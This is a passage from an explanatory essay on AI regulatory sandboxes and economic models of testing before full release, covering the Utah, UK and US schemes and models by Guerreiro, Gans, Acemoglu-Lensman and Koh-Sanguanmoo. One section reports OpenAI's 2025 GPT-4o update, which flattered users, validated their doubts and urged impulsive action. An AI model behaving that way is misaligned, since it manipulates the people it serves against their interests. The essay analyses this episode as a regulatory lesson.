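A later agreement, which Utah announced in January 2026, relaxed the rules much further by allowing the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can work alone.

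Having doctors review the first 250 renewals is a form of staged permissiveness, and it is enough to catch a common fault. But if the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250. Doctronic had also given the state a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Those cases are weak evidence about renewals, where the danger may be a side effect the patient hasn't mentioned. A better test would have doctors keep reviewing a random sample after the first 250, so that the state could detect rarer mistakes and any change in the software.

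Utah can relax only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software, and a state agreement doesn't bind it.

### Britain's AI Airlock and the proposed Growth Lab

Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024. The Airlock does not waive any rules, but companies and the regulator use it to work out what evidence would show that a new kind of medical AI is safe, often with simulations or old data instead of current patients.

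The pilot included five technologies and ran until April 2025. Philips brought software that drafts summaries of radiology reports, which raises the question of how to measure whether a summary omits something important. AutoMedica brought a system that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines and needed a way to detect invented answers. Newton's Tree worked on monitoring AI after a hospital installs it, when changes in patients or equipment can make the software less accurate.

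The MHRA published the pilot's findings in October 2025. Most concerned gaps in the guidance on testing for invented answers, explaining a system's output to clinicians and monitoring products after sale. These findings are useful for writing guidance, but the pilot didn't measure whether patients were better off. Seven more technologies joined a second phase that autumn.

The Airlock addresses one criticism of the FCA's sandbox, that the FCA never designed it to improve the rules. The MHRA chose products partly because each raised a regulatory problem that other companies would also face. Much of the work used simulations, which reduced the risk to patients but can't show how a tired doctor will use the software.

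In October 2025 the British government proposed the AI Growth Lab, which would let companies in many industries test AI while the government or a regulator temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. If a test went well, the government could make the change permanent. Ministers said that some rules would be off limits, including those on consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property.

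The government's call for evidence closed in January 2026. Regulators generally can't suspend Acts of Parliament, so the lab would need new legislation to work as proposed. The biggest practical difficulty may be deciding what belongs on the protected list. Many rules that slow down AI products exist for safety, so a strict reading of the list would leave little to relax, while a loose reading would mean the promise offered little real protection.

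### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. The company would have to describe the possible harms to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them. OSTP would send the request to each agency whose rules it affects.

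A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. If an agency didn't decide within 90 days, OSTP would presume the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director of OSTP, who could overrule it. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. OSTP would also recommend rules for Congress to change or repeal.

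Supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that old rules block useful products for no good reason. A regulation written for human operators may forbid a safer automated system because nobody had imagined one. Agencies have little incentive to fix such rules, since officials get blamed for accidents but rarely for products that never appeared. The FAA's slow progress on drone deliveries is some evidence for this argument. A deadline would make agencies respond, and an appeal would stop one cautious office from holding up a product indefinitely.

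Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected that the bill would make the public test subjects and excuse companies from rules that protect people. The power to overrule refusals is a particular concern because the White House could side with a politically connected company against the agency that understands the danger. Ten years is also very long for an experiment, and customers will depend on a product that has been sold under a waiver for that long.

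The 90-day rule would matter most when many companies apply at once. Suppose an American agency received 142 requests, as many as the FCA's sandbox did in its latest year, and had the staff to examine only 40 in time. The other 102 would go ahead without objection from the agency, including any it would have refused. Article 60 of the AI Act also treats silence as approval, after only thirty days, but that approval applies to a short test with consenting participants, whereas under the American bill it would apply to a two-year waiver.

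A compromise could keep the deadline but change what happens when an agency misses it. For example, OSTP could approve only a small six-month trial by default, or require the agency to explain the delay to Congress. Either option would press slow agencies to act without treating a product as safe enough just because an agency lacked the staff to review it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

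### Frontier models fall mostly outside these schemes

None of these schemes was built to control how developers train frontier models or when they release them. Utah's best-known agreements cover work that state law reserves for licensed professionals, and the Airlock admits only medical technology. Article 57 applies to AI systems. Under the AI Act, a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained network inside it. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under separate rules. Developers of the largest models, which the Act identifies mainly by computing power, must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to train or release a model.

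The 2026 amendment creates the clearest exception. It allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to open an EU-level sandbox for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app appear to qualify. Testing such a product could teach the AI Office a lot about the model inside it. But the test would cover only that product, and the developer could meanwhile sell access to the same model to thousands of other businesses.

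The EU's AI Office may never set up its own sandbox. Under the 2025 proposal, it would have set one up from 2028, according to a Council of the EU document. Under the final law, the office "may" do so, and there is no date. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority, and very few of them train frontier models.

The SANDBOX Act doesn't exclude frontier developers either. But when Cruz introduced it, no federal rule required permission to train or release a general-purpose model, so there was no such requirement to waive. This is the basic reason frontier developers don't use sandboxes. A sandbox attracts companies by making a rule easier to satisfy or by suspending it, and a developer that can already release its model has little to gain from entering.

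Government testing institutes come closer to a frontier sandbox in practice. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements that don't give either government the power to stop a release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter scheme, in which developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. This would be strict-first regulation that doesn't relax any rules in return for taking part.

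### What a frontier sandbox would need

Developers would first need a reason to enter a sandbox for frontier models. A government could make entry compulsory above some level of capability, or prohibit general release until a developer had completed a test. It could also offer a reward, such as faster approval for products built on the model. A purely voluntary scheme would tend to attract careful developers and miss those that most need supervision.

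The test would have to begin before general release, and probably before the developer's own staff used the model widely, because a model with access to a company's computers can cause damage even if it has no customers. The regulator would also need to examine versions of the model without the usual safeguards. Testing the finished product shows how well the safeguards work, but may not show what the model could do if someone removed them.

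Limiting the number of users would help less than it does in finance, where it also limits the possible losses. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people try a model, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of being both willing and able to use it for a deadly attack. The chance that the test includes at least one such person is about 1%. With 100 million users, there would be about 1,000 such people. The small test makes an attack far less likely, but an attack during the test could kill as many people as one after general release.

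A frontier sandbox would therefore have to control who uses the model and what it can reach. Developers already release some models to chosen users first, and a regulator could build on this by requiring identity checks, logs of the model's actions and limits on its access to outside systems. Most evidence about severe dangers would have to come from specialists who try to make the model do harm in isolated conditions. Informed consent is less useful here than in an Article 60 test, because the victims of a cyberattack would not have consented to the test.

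The regulator would need the power to stop both the developer's internal use of the model and its public release within hours. The developer would have to protect the model's weights from theft, because the sandbox's limits could not be enforced on a stolen copy. A significant change to the model, such as further training, should require another test, much as certain changes to a driverless car service in California require a new permit decision.

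Finally, the plan would have to state in advance which results would allow a wider release and which would prevent it. A model that passed the test could be released on the developer's own servers. Publishing the weights would be irreversible, so it should require a separate decision with stronger evidence.

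## When testing before full release pays

Testing a product on a few people limits the damage if it is harmful, but it also makes everyone else wait for a product that may be safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off with two periods, a short run and a long run. In the short run, an AI developer can release its product to everyone or only to a limited group, and the limited release may reveal how much harm the product does. The developer then either releases the product generally or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer releases the product too widely too early, because it expects less harm than the rest of society does and bears little of the harm itself.

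### A worked example

Suppose that releasing an AI product to everyone brings benefits of 100 per period. If the product is harmful, it also causes damage of 1,000 per period, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. A test on 1% of the population always reveals the truth, after which the government withdraws a harmful product. Both periods count equally. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

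Releasing the product to everyone immediately is worth 100 − 1,000*p* in the first period. By the second period everyone knows whether the product is harmful, so it is worth 100 if it is safe and nothing if it isn't, or 100(1 − *p*) on average. The total is 200 − 1,100*p*. Testing first divides the first period's value by 100 and leaves the second's unchanged, for a total of 101 − 110*p*.

| Chance that the product is harmful | Release to everyone first | Test on 1% first | Ban |
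|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 15% | 35 | 84.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −20 | 79 | 0 |

The two policies are equally good when *p* is 10%, because the expected damage in one period, 100, then equals the benefit. The government learns the same thing by the second period under either policy, so the policies differ only in what happens during the first period to the 99% of people outside the test. Testing protects these people if they can expect to lose from the product, but needlessly delays their gains if they can expect to benefit. To choose between the two policies, a government therefore only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 10%. A ban is better than testing only if *p* is above about 92%.

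### The benefit and cost of information

Real tests sometimes reveal nothing, and larger ones are usually more likely to find something. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore ask how large a test should be. Their model separates harm to users, to other people and to the developer, but it is easier to follow if the three are added together.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people in the population |
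| *m* | Number of people in the test |
| *u* | Value of the product to one user |
| *h*₁ | Total harm society expects from one person's use, before the test |
| *h*₂ | The same expectation after the test results |
| *β* | Weight on the long run, with 1 − *β* on the short run |
| *κ* | Number of testers needed to be certain of learning something |
| *α* | How the chance of learning grows with the size of the test (between 0 and 1) |

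If *u* is at least as large as *h*₁, the product is a good bet already and society should release it at once. Otherwise each extra tester is a bad bet, and society should accept it only for the information. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the two sides in a ratio:

Λ = [*β* / (1 − *β*)] × E[max(*u* − *h*₂, 0)] / (*h*₁ − *u*)

The denominator is the expected loss from letting one more person use the product now. The numerator is the expected gain per person from being able to decide later. E averages over the possible test results, and the "max" counts a bad result as zero because society would withdraw the product instead of suffering the harm. Without the power to withdraw it, the information would be worthless.

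Testing before full release is worth much more when a small sample is enough to reveal the truth. A test of *m* people reveals it with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, and the best test size is *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*. In the worked example with *p* at 20%, Λ is 80/100, or 0.8. Suppose that only a release to the whole population is certain to reveal the truth (*κ* = *N*) and that *α* is one half, so that a test on a quarter of the population has a 50% chance of revealing it. The best test then covers 16% of the population and has a 40% chance of success. It is worth 16, compared with 79 for a test on 1% of people that always reveals the truth.

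### Why taxes on harm fall short

When a company harms other people, economists usually recommend taxing it by the amount of the harm. The developer in this model charges each user as much as the product is worth to them, so it collects the whole benefit of 100. If it must also pay for all the damage, it faces the same gains and losses as society. A developer that shared society's beliefs would then make the right decision without further rules.

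The tax stops working when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the regulator puts *p* at 20% and the developer puts it at 5%. The developer then expects to pay 50 in the first period, while the regulator expects it to owe 200. The developer values immediate release at 145 and testing at 95.5, so it releases. The regulator values immediate release at −20 and testing at 79. If the regulator is right, the developer may owe a large tax bill, but only after the damage has occurred.

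Limited liability causes a similar failure even if both sides agree about the risk. If the developer cannot pay more than its revenue, its expected liability at a 20% risk falls from 200 to 20. Immediate release is then worth 160 to the developer, about twice as much as testing.

A regulator could instead charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works in the second period, when the regulator can set the tax at zero for a good product and take all the revenue from a bad one. But a developer that disagrees with the regulator about the risk will still choose the wrong test size. Suppose the best test covers 16% of the population, and the regulator charges 200 for a full release and proportionately less for a smaller one. A developer that agrees with the regulator will test on 16%. One that puts the risk at 5% is more confident that a test will lead to a profitable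 release, so it will test on about 23%. Raising the tax would shrink the second developer's test, but it would also push the first developer's below 16%.

The regulator could set the right tax for each developer if it knew what each one believed. But optimistic developers would have to pay more, so every developer would have a reason to say it was worried.

A limit on the size of the test avoids this problem. Without a tax, every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the optimal one, so a cap of 16% leads all of them to test on exactly 16%. The regulator then reviews the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. It needs the test results and its own estimate of the risk, but does not need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, required testing followed by the regulator's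 decision achieves the best possible outcome.

Their result against taxes applies to taxes that charge the same amount for each user. They acknowledge that a regulator could get the same outcome by confiscating the revenue of any developer whose test was the wrong size. But to do this, the regulator must already know the right size, so the tax is in effect a cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, also favour a hard limit, because a regulator can't know in advance what a developer will learn privately. The limit is meant to guard against weak optimism, where the absence of bad news makes a developer confident enough to continue, but not as confident as the regulator would need to be.

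#### Whose estimate should count?

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, but a developer can fairly object that it knows its product better. Society loses 49.5 if a regulator requires testing because it believes the risk is 20% when it is really 5%, and 99 if a developer releases because it believes the risk is 5% when it is really 20%. With these figures, required testing is the better policy if the regulator has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can make companies pay. Testing and approval become more attractive as those conditions fail.

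The result also assumes that the product is fixed. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel a system to build, and assumed that the harms of more novel systems were more uncertain. They found that neither approval nor required testing was enough, because developers would still build systems that were too risky. Required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. Frontier developers do choose what to build, so a government that adopts testing and approval should probably keep liability too.

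### When faster adoption teaches more

A small test is much less attractive if harm becomes visible only through wide use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance of noticing a harmful product's effects equals the share of the population using it. Under that assumption, a test on 1% of people would detect a harmful product only 1% of the time.

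Gans finds that if a government can reverse adoption, it should choose either full adoption or none. Write *b* for the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* for the damage if the product is harmful, and *δ* for the weight on the second period relative to the first. Full adoption is better than none whenever

*p* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(His 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the line before it in the proof implies a plus.) With the figures from the worked example, the limit is about 18%, compared with 10% if the government had no chance to learn. At a risk of 15%, full release loses 50 on average in the first period but gains 85 in the second, because by then the government knows whether to continue. A 1% test would lose 0.5 and leave the government almost as unsure as before, so it would still not want to release the product.

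This reason to move quickly disappears if researchers can find the harm in a laboratory. Gans contrasts his model with one by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which evidence arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so a government learns nothing extra by hurrying. But he points out that laboratories can miss what happens once people adjust to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only once it is widely used.

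Whether a small test is enough therefore depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000 at random, and the product will eventually have 100 million users. A test on 1% of them covers a million people and should produce about ten cases, which is enough to detect the fault if somebody is looking for it. Now suppose the product stops schools from telling whether pupils did their own homework. If only 1% of pupils have it, teachers may barely notice, and the test will reveal little about what happens when everyone has it. Guerreiro and colleagues' assumptions fit the first example better, and Gans's fit the second.

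In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans expects some consequences of AI to be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### What has to be true for testing to work

The case for testing first rests on three premises:

- Harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a small test does little damage.
- Harm shows up during the test.
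- Harm stops when the developer withdraws the product.

One malicious user could make the first premise false, and a stolen or downloaded copy of a model could make the third false. Even when both hold, a harmful product can get good test results.

#### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tried the update on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those of other users. The results looked good because these users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly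 off, but the company released it because of the users' reactions.

The update reached everyone on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The third premise held up well here, at least for the model itself. The episode also partly supports Gans, since general release exposed within days a problem that the small test had missed.

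The main problem, though, was probably that OpenAI's checks before release did not measure sycophancy. A test ten times larger might only have collected ten times as many favourable ratings. People often enjoy flattery, so their approval is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Guerreiro and colleagues consider harms of this kind, which users do to themselves without taking them into account. In their model, users who ignore such harm will pay more for the product, so the developer cannot detect the harm from sales. They still recommend testing and approval, but the test has to measure the harm directly.

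#### Harm that takes longer than the test

*30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI partly blaming itself for giving users' immediate reactions too much weight and not properly considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One flattering answer may do little harm, but months of them could change how a person makes decisions.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm during the test differs from long-run harm only by a random amount that averages zero. Their test is therefore imprecise but unbiased. If harm builds up slowly, however, a test would make products look safer than they are.

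A test that misses slow harm can quickly lose its value. Suppose that the 1% test, again with *p* at 20%, catches only half of harmful products. Out of 100 products, 80 are safe and pass, 10 are harmful and fail, and 10 are harmful and pass. About 11% of the products that pass are harmful, which is more than the 10% at which release breaks even. A careful government would not release a product even if it passed, so it would gain nothing from the test. A government that treated a pass as proof of safety would have an expected loss of 11, which is worse than if it had banned the product. Releasing products that pass is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 56% of harmful products.

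The two-period example exaggerates this danger, because a real government could still withdraw the product later if harm appeared. It could also run a longer test, though society would lose 99 for each extra period if the product were safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Their model assumes that scaling is irreversible, but gradual expansion also makes sense for a reversible product whose harms are slow to appear, because fewer people will be using it when the harm appears.

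#### Testers who differ from the public

By the time of the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test group of volunteers and selected partners might include nobody in a mental health crisis, whereas a random sample of users would include some, though perhaps too few to noticeably change an average.

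Guerreiro and colleagues offer Project Glasswing as an example of the testing they have in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. About 50 partners used it, and within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

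These results are good evidence of what the model can do but poor evidence of how the public would use it. The partners were organisations that build and maintain important software, so they had every reason to fix the flaws they found. If none of them used the model to attack a hospital, that is almost no evidence of how many members of the public would try. Testing with a fair sample of the public would measure misuse better, but it would be much more dangerous.

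Anthropic also had a different purpose from the developer in the economic model. It already believed that models this capable could cause severe harm, and that no company had strong enough safeguards to prevent it. It restricted the release mainly to give defenders a head start. It later gave about 150 more organisations access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

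A limited release can be justified even if it reveals nothing new about the risk, because it gives defenders a head start on reducing the damage. In the worked example with *p* at 20%, reducing the damage from 1,000 to 500 would be enough for full release to break even. But this work can be slow. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had fixed 75.

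## How irreversible harm changes the calculation

In the worked example, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the government withdraws a harmful product after one period and the damage stops. But some damage lasts after its cause is gone. A lake can stay acidic for years after the power stations upwind have closed, and nobody can bring back people killed in an accident. Such harm changes the choice between releasing a product to everyone, testing it on 1% of the population and banning it.

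Suppose that any damage from the first period recurs in the second, even though the product is gone. Releasing to everyone first is then worth 200 − 2,100*p*, where *p* is still the chance that the product is harmful, and testing first is worth 101 − 120*p*. The two policies are now equally good when the risk is 5%, instead of 10%. If the damage occurred in a total of ten periods, they would be equally good at 1%. Recurring damage affects the calculation in the same way as a larger one-time loss, so a small permanent harm can be easier to accept than a huge temporary one.

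Now suppose the damage does stop when the government withdraws the product, but it comes to 1,000 no matter how many people use it. This could happen if a single malicious user were enough to cause a disaster. A test on real users then carries the whole risk for 1% of the benefit.

| How the harm behaves | Release first, *p* = 5% | Test first, *p* = 5% | Release first, *p* = 20% | Test first, *p* = 20% |
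|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the number of users and stops on withdrawal | 145 | 95.5 | −20 | 79 |
| Grows with the number of users and recurs after withdrawal | 95 | 95 | −220 | 77 |
| Is the same for any number of users and stops on withdrawal | 145 | 46 | −20 | −119 |

A ban is worth 0 in every case. When harm doesn't depend on the number of users, testing on real users is worth 99 less than immediate release at every level of risk, so it is never the best choice. The government should allow immediate release if the risk is below about 18% and ban the product if the risk is higher.

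A laboratory test would be a better option. If it reliably showed in one period whether the product was safe, it would be worth 80 at a risk of 20%, because it would delay a safe product without exposing anyone to a harmful one.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied irreversible choices by looking at forests and roads. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. The argument rests on what economists now call option value (or quasi-option value), the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

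The example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, is a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose the farmland would be worth 100 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 50 in the first period. In the second it will be worth 250 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as a plant that yields a medicine, and 10 if it doesn't, with equal chances. (These figures are invented.)

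A conventional analysis averages the forest's two possible values to get 130. Keeping the forest is then worth 180 over both periods and clearing it is worth 200, so the government clears it. But the government could keep the forest for one period, find out what is in it, and clear it only if it is worth 10. This plan is worth 50 plus the average of 250 and 100, or 225. Being able to decide later adds 45 to the value of keeping the forest, which is enough to reverse the decision.

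Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Option value does not rule out irreversible actions. If the farmland were worth 130 in the first period, clearing the forest at once would be worth 230 and would still be the right decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes a passage from the 1974 paper that makes the same point. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the decision-maker then weighs them against the costs as usual. Option value can also be fairly small. In a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, it mattered considerably less than basic questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the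 rest of the world.

The forest example assumes that a government learns by waiting. A biologist can study the plants while the forest is standing, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger. They add that the amount of development needed matters, since a few exploratory wells may reveal as much as a whole oilfield. In their view, people can usually study environmental costs without causing them first. Gans and economists who favour a slower start disagree mainly about whether the same is true of AI. Gans expects harms to appear through use.

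### Delay and regulation can be irreversible too

A government that delays a useful product gives up benefits it can't recover, such as the lives a medicine would have saved in the meantime. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also miss a window of opportunity. Waiting helps only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action itself will have improved.

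Regulation has irreversible costs of its own. If a government makes coal-burning power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, their owners can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) worked out how these costs trade off against irreversible damage.

In his example, a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, and a conventional analysis finds that it would leave society $0.5 billion better off. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year, but after ten years that will change to either $10 or $30. If it falls to $10, the policy will not have been worth its cost. Waiting ten years to find out is $87 million better than acting now. This assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is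 $162 million better than waiting.

Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck changed the two possible figures to $0 and $40, which have the same average as the original pair, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. It rose because the government would regret having spent the $2 billion if the better good outcome occurred. The worse bad outcome did not affect the comparison, because the government would adopt the policy in ten years in that case. A wide range of possible outcomes is therefore not enough on its own to justify early regulation.

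This result is less reassuring for sudden disasters. Pollution in the example builds up gradually, so a ten-year delay adds ten years of pollution and the government can still act afterwards. If a sudden disaster happened during the delay, acting afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

Early rules are easier to justify when a government can easily reverse them, which is Pindyck's argument applied to Collingridge's advice. Most of the costs of a reporting requirement stop once the government repeals it, but a long ban may be harder to undo if research teams have dispersed or companies have moved abroad.

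### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the disaster happens, it causes continuing damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

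A sector should adopt the new technology once

gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes all future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As *μ* falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best adoption path is therefore gradual and typically speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

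Surprisingly, they find that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes it much worse to be stuck with a harmful technology. For example, with future losses discounted at 4% a year, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows 3.8%. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so the benefits lost in a short delay matter less by comparison.

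The working paper of the same name, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), gives a numerical example. It assumes an initial 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, an average wait of 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and annual damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. The first two rows of the table come from applying the paper's formula to these figures.

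| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors should adopt it | After about 18 years | After about 9 years |
| Share of sectors using it after 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| Every sector should use it | After about 40 years | After almost 60 years |

The faster technology should start earlier, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it should then spread more slowly.

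These results assume that the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, that society isn't averse to risk, and that it can't find safer ways to use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. The 3.8% case also depends heavily on the discount rate. If the rate were 5%, the future loss would be worth 83 instead of 500.

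The most doubtful assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the 2.6% example, no sector uses it for about 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9%. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is reasonable for some dangers, but not for those that Gans expects to emerge only through wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. It gives good reason to think that rapid progress can justify more care, but the figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI.

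In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies bear only part of the damage a technology causes, so they adopt it too early and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax tailored to each sector would solve both problems, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and allow it everywhere else. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation. They call it a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised test and is closer to strict-first regulation of selected sectors.

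### A hard limit on development

Everyone in that model has the same information, but a real developer usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. In the November 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer is learning. In their model, the developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator, and neither can undo advances in the technology.

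One proposal is to let the developer proceed freely, with no extra tax, up to a hard limit. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it were running the project itself with only the information it has. It raises the limit when its own evidence improves and lowers it when that evidence gets worse, regardless of the developer's confidence.

An "adaptive sandbox" can limit either research or deployment. It resembles drug trials, in which companies give a new medicine to more people in each phase and the regulator can stop the trial between phases.

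Below the limit, the developer's decisions are useful evidence. If a developer that is fairly relaxed about risk wants to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would too. A subsidy would weaken this safeguard by giving a developer with bad news a reason to carry on. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this to a legal review of financial sandboxes, which found that regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the companies they admitted.

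A developer's wish to continue is harder to interpret. The developer may have excellent evidence that the technology is safe, or may be only weakly optimistic because there has been no bad news. The regulator can't tell which, so the limit has to apply in both cases.

#### Two years without a disaster

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each month. After 24 months without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous is

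(0.1 × 0.98²⁴) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98²⁴) ≈ 6.4%.

The two quiet years are weak evidence because a dangerous technology would have had a 62% chance of getting through them without a disaster.

Suppose also that the developer is willing to expand once the probability falls below 8%, while the regulator wants it below 2%. The developer is satisfied after 13 months, but the regulator would have to wait seven years. If the developer had learned nothing, its estimate would have stayed at 10% and it would not have expanded, so a little learning can lead to a worse outcome than none.

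OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that learning alone is not enough protection when disasters are rare and severe, because a developer can become more confident every month until the disaster happens.

A tax does not reliably solve this problem. A regulator can set a tax that gives the developer the right incentives at the start, but that tax may no longer restrain the developer once the developer becomes more confident. Even a modest difference in caution can matter. In one example, the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. If the developer's is 1.6, the regulator's worst expected outcome under a tax levels off as the technology advances, but if the developer's is 1.4, that outcome worsens without limit.

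#### What "robust" and "time-consistent" mean

A policy is robust, as the term is used here, if it gives the best possible guarantee to a regulator that doesn't know how the developer learns or how much risk the developer will accept. With the hard limit, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the project itself. No other policy can guarantee more, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

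Some other policies offer the same guarantee, such as a limit combined with a reward for developers that reach it. But the reward would encourage a developer with bad news to continue, so the plain limit does at least as well in every case and better in some.

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give in has little reason to take its rules seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when development happens in a finite number of steps, the adaptive limit is the only robust policy that is time-consistent. Under this limit, if a developer stops early in the hope of getting easier terms, the regulator can infer that the developer has seen bad news, so the regulator has no reason to offer them. If the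 developer reaches the limit and asks to go further, it may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator still has a reason to refuse.

In their 2026 follow-up on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives researchers time to make the technology safer and governments time to prepare, even if no one learns whether the technology was dangerous.

### Is the worst case a good guide?

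A government that judged every product by its worst possible outcome would approve very little. The hard limit may hold back a developer with excellent private evidence of safety, and the public then loses the benefits. This objection is serious, and Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that planning for the worst case is often a poor way to make policy. They give two reasons why its drawbacks are smaller here than they seem.

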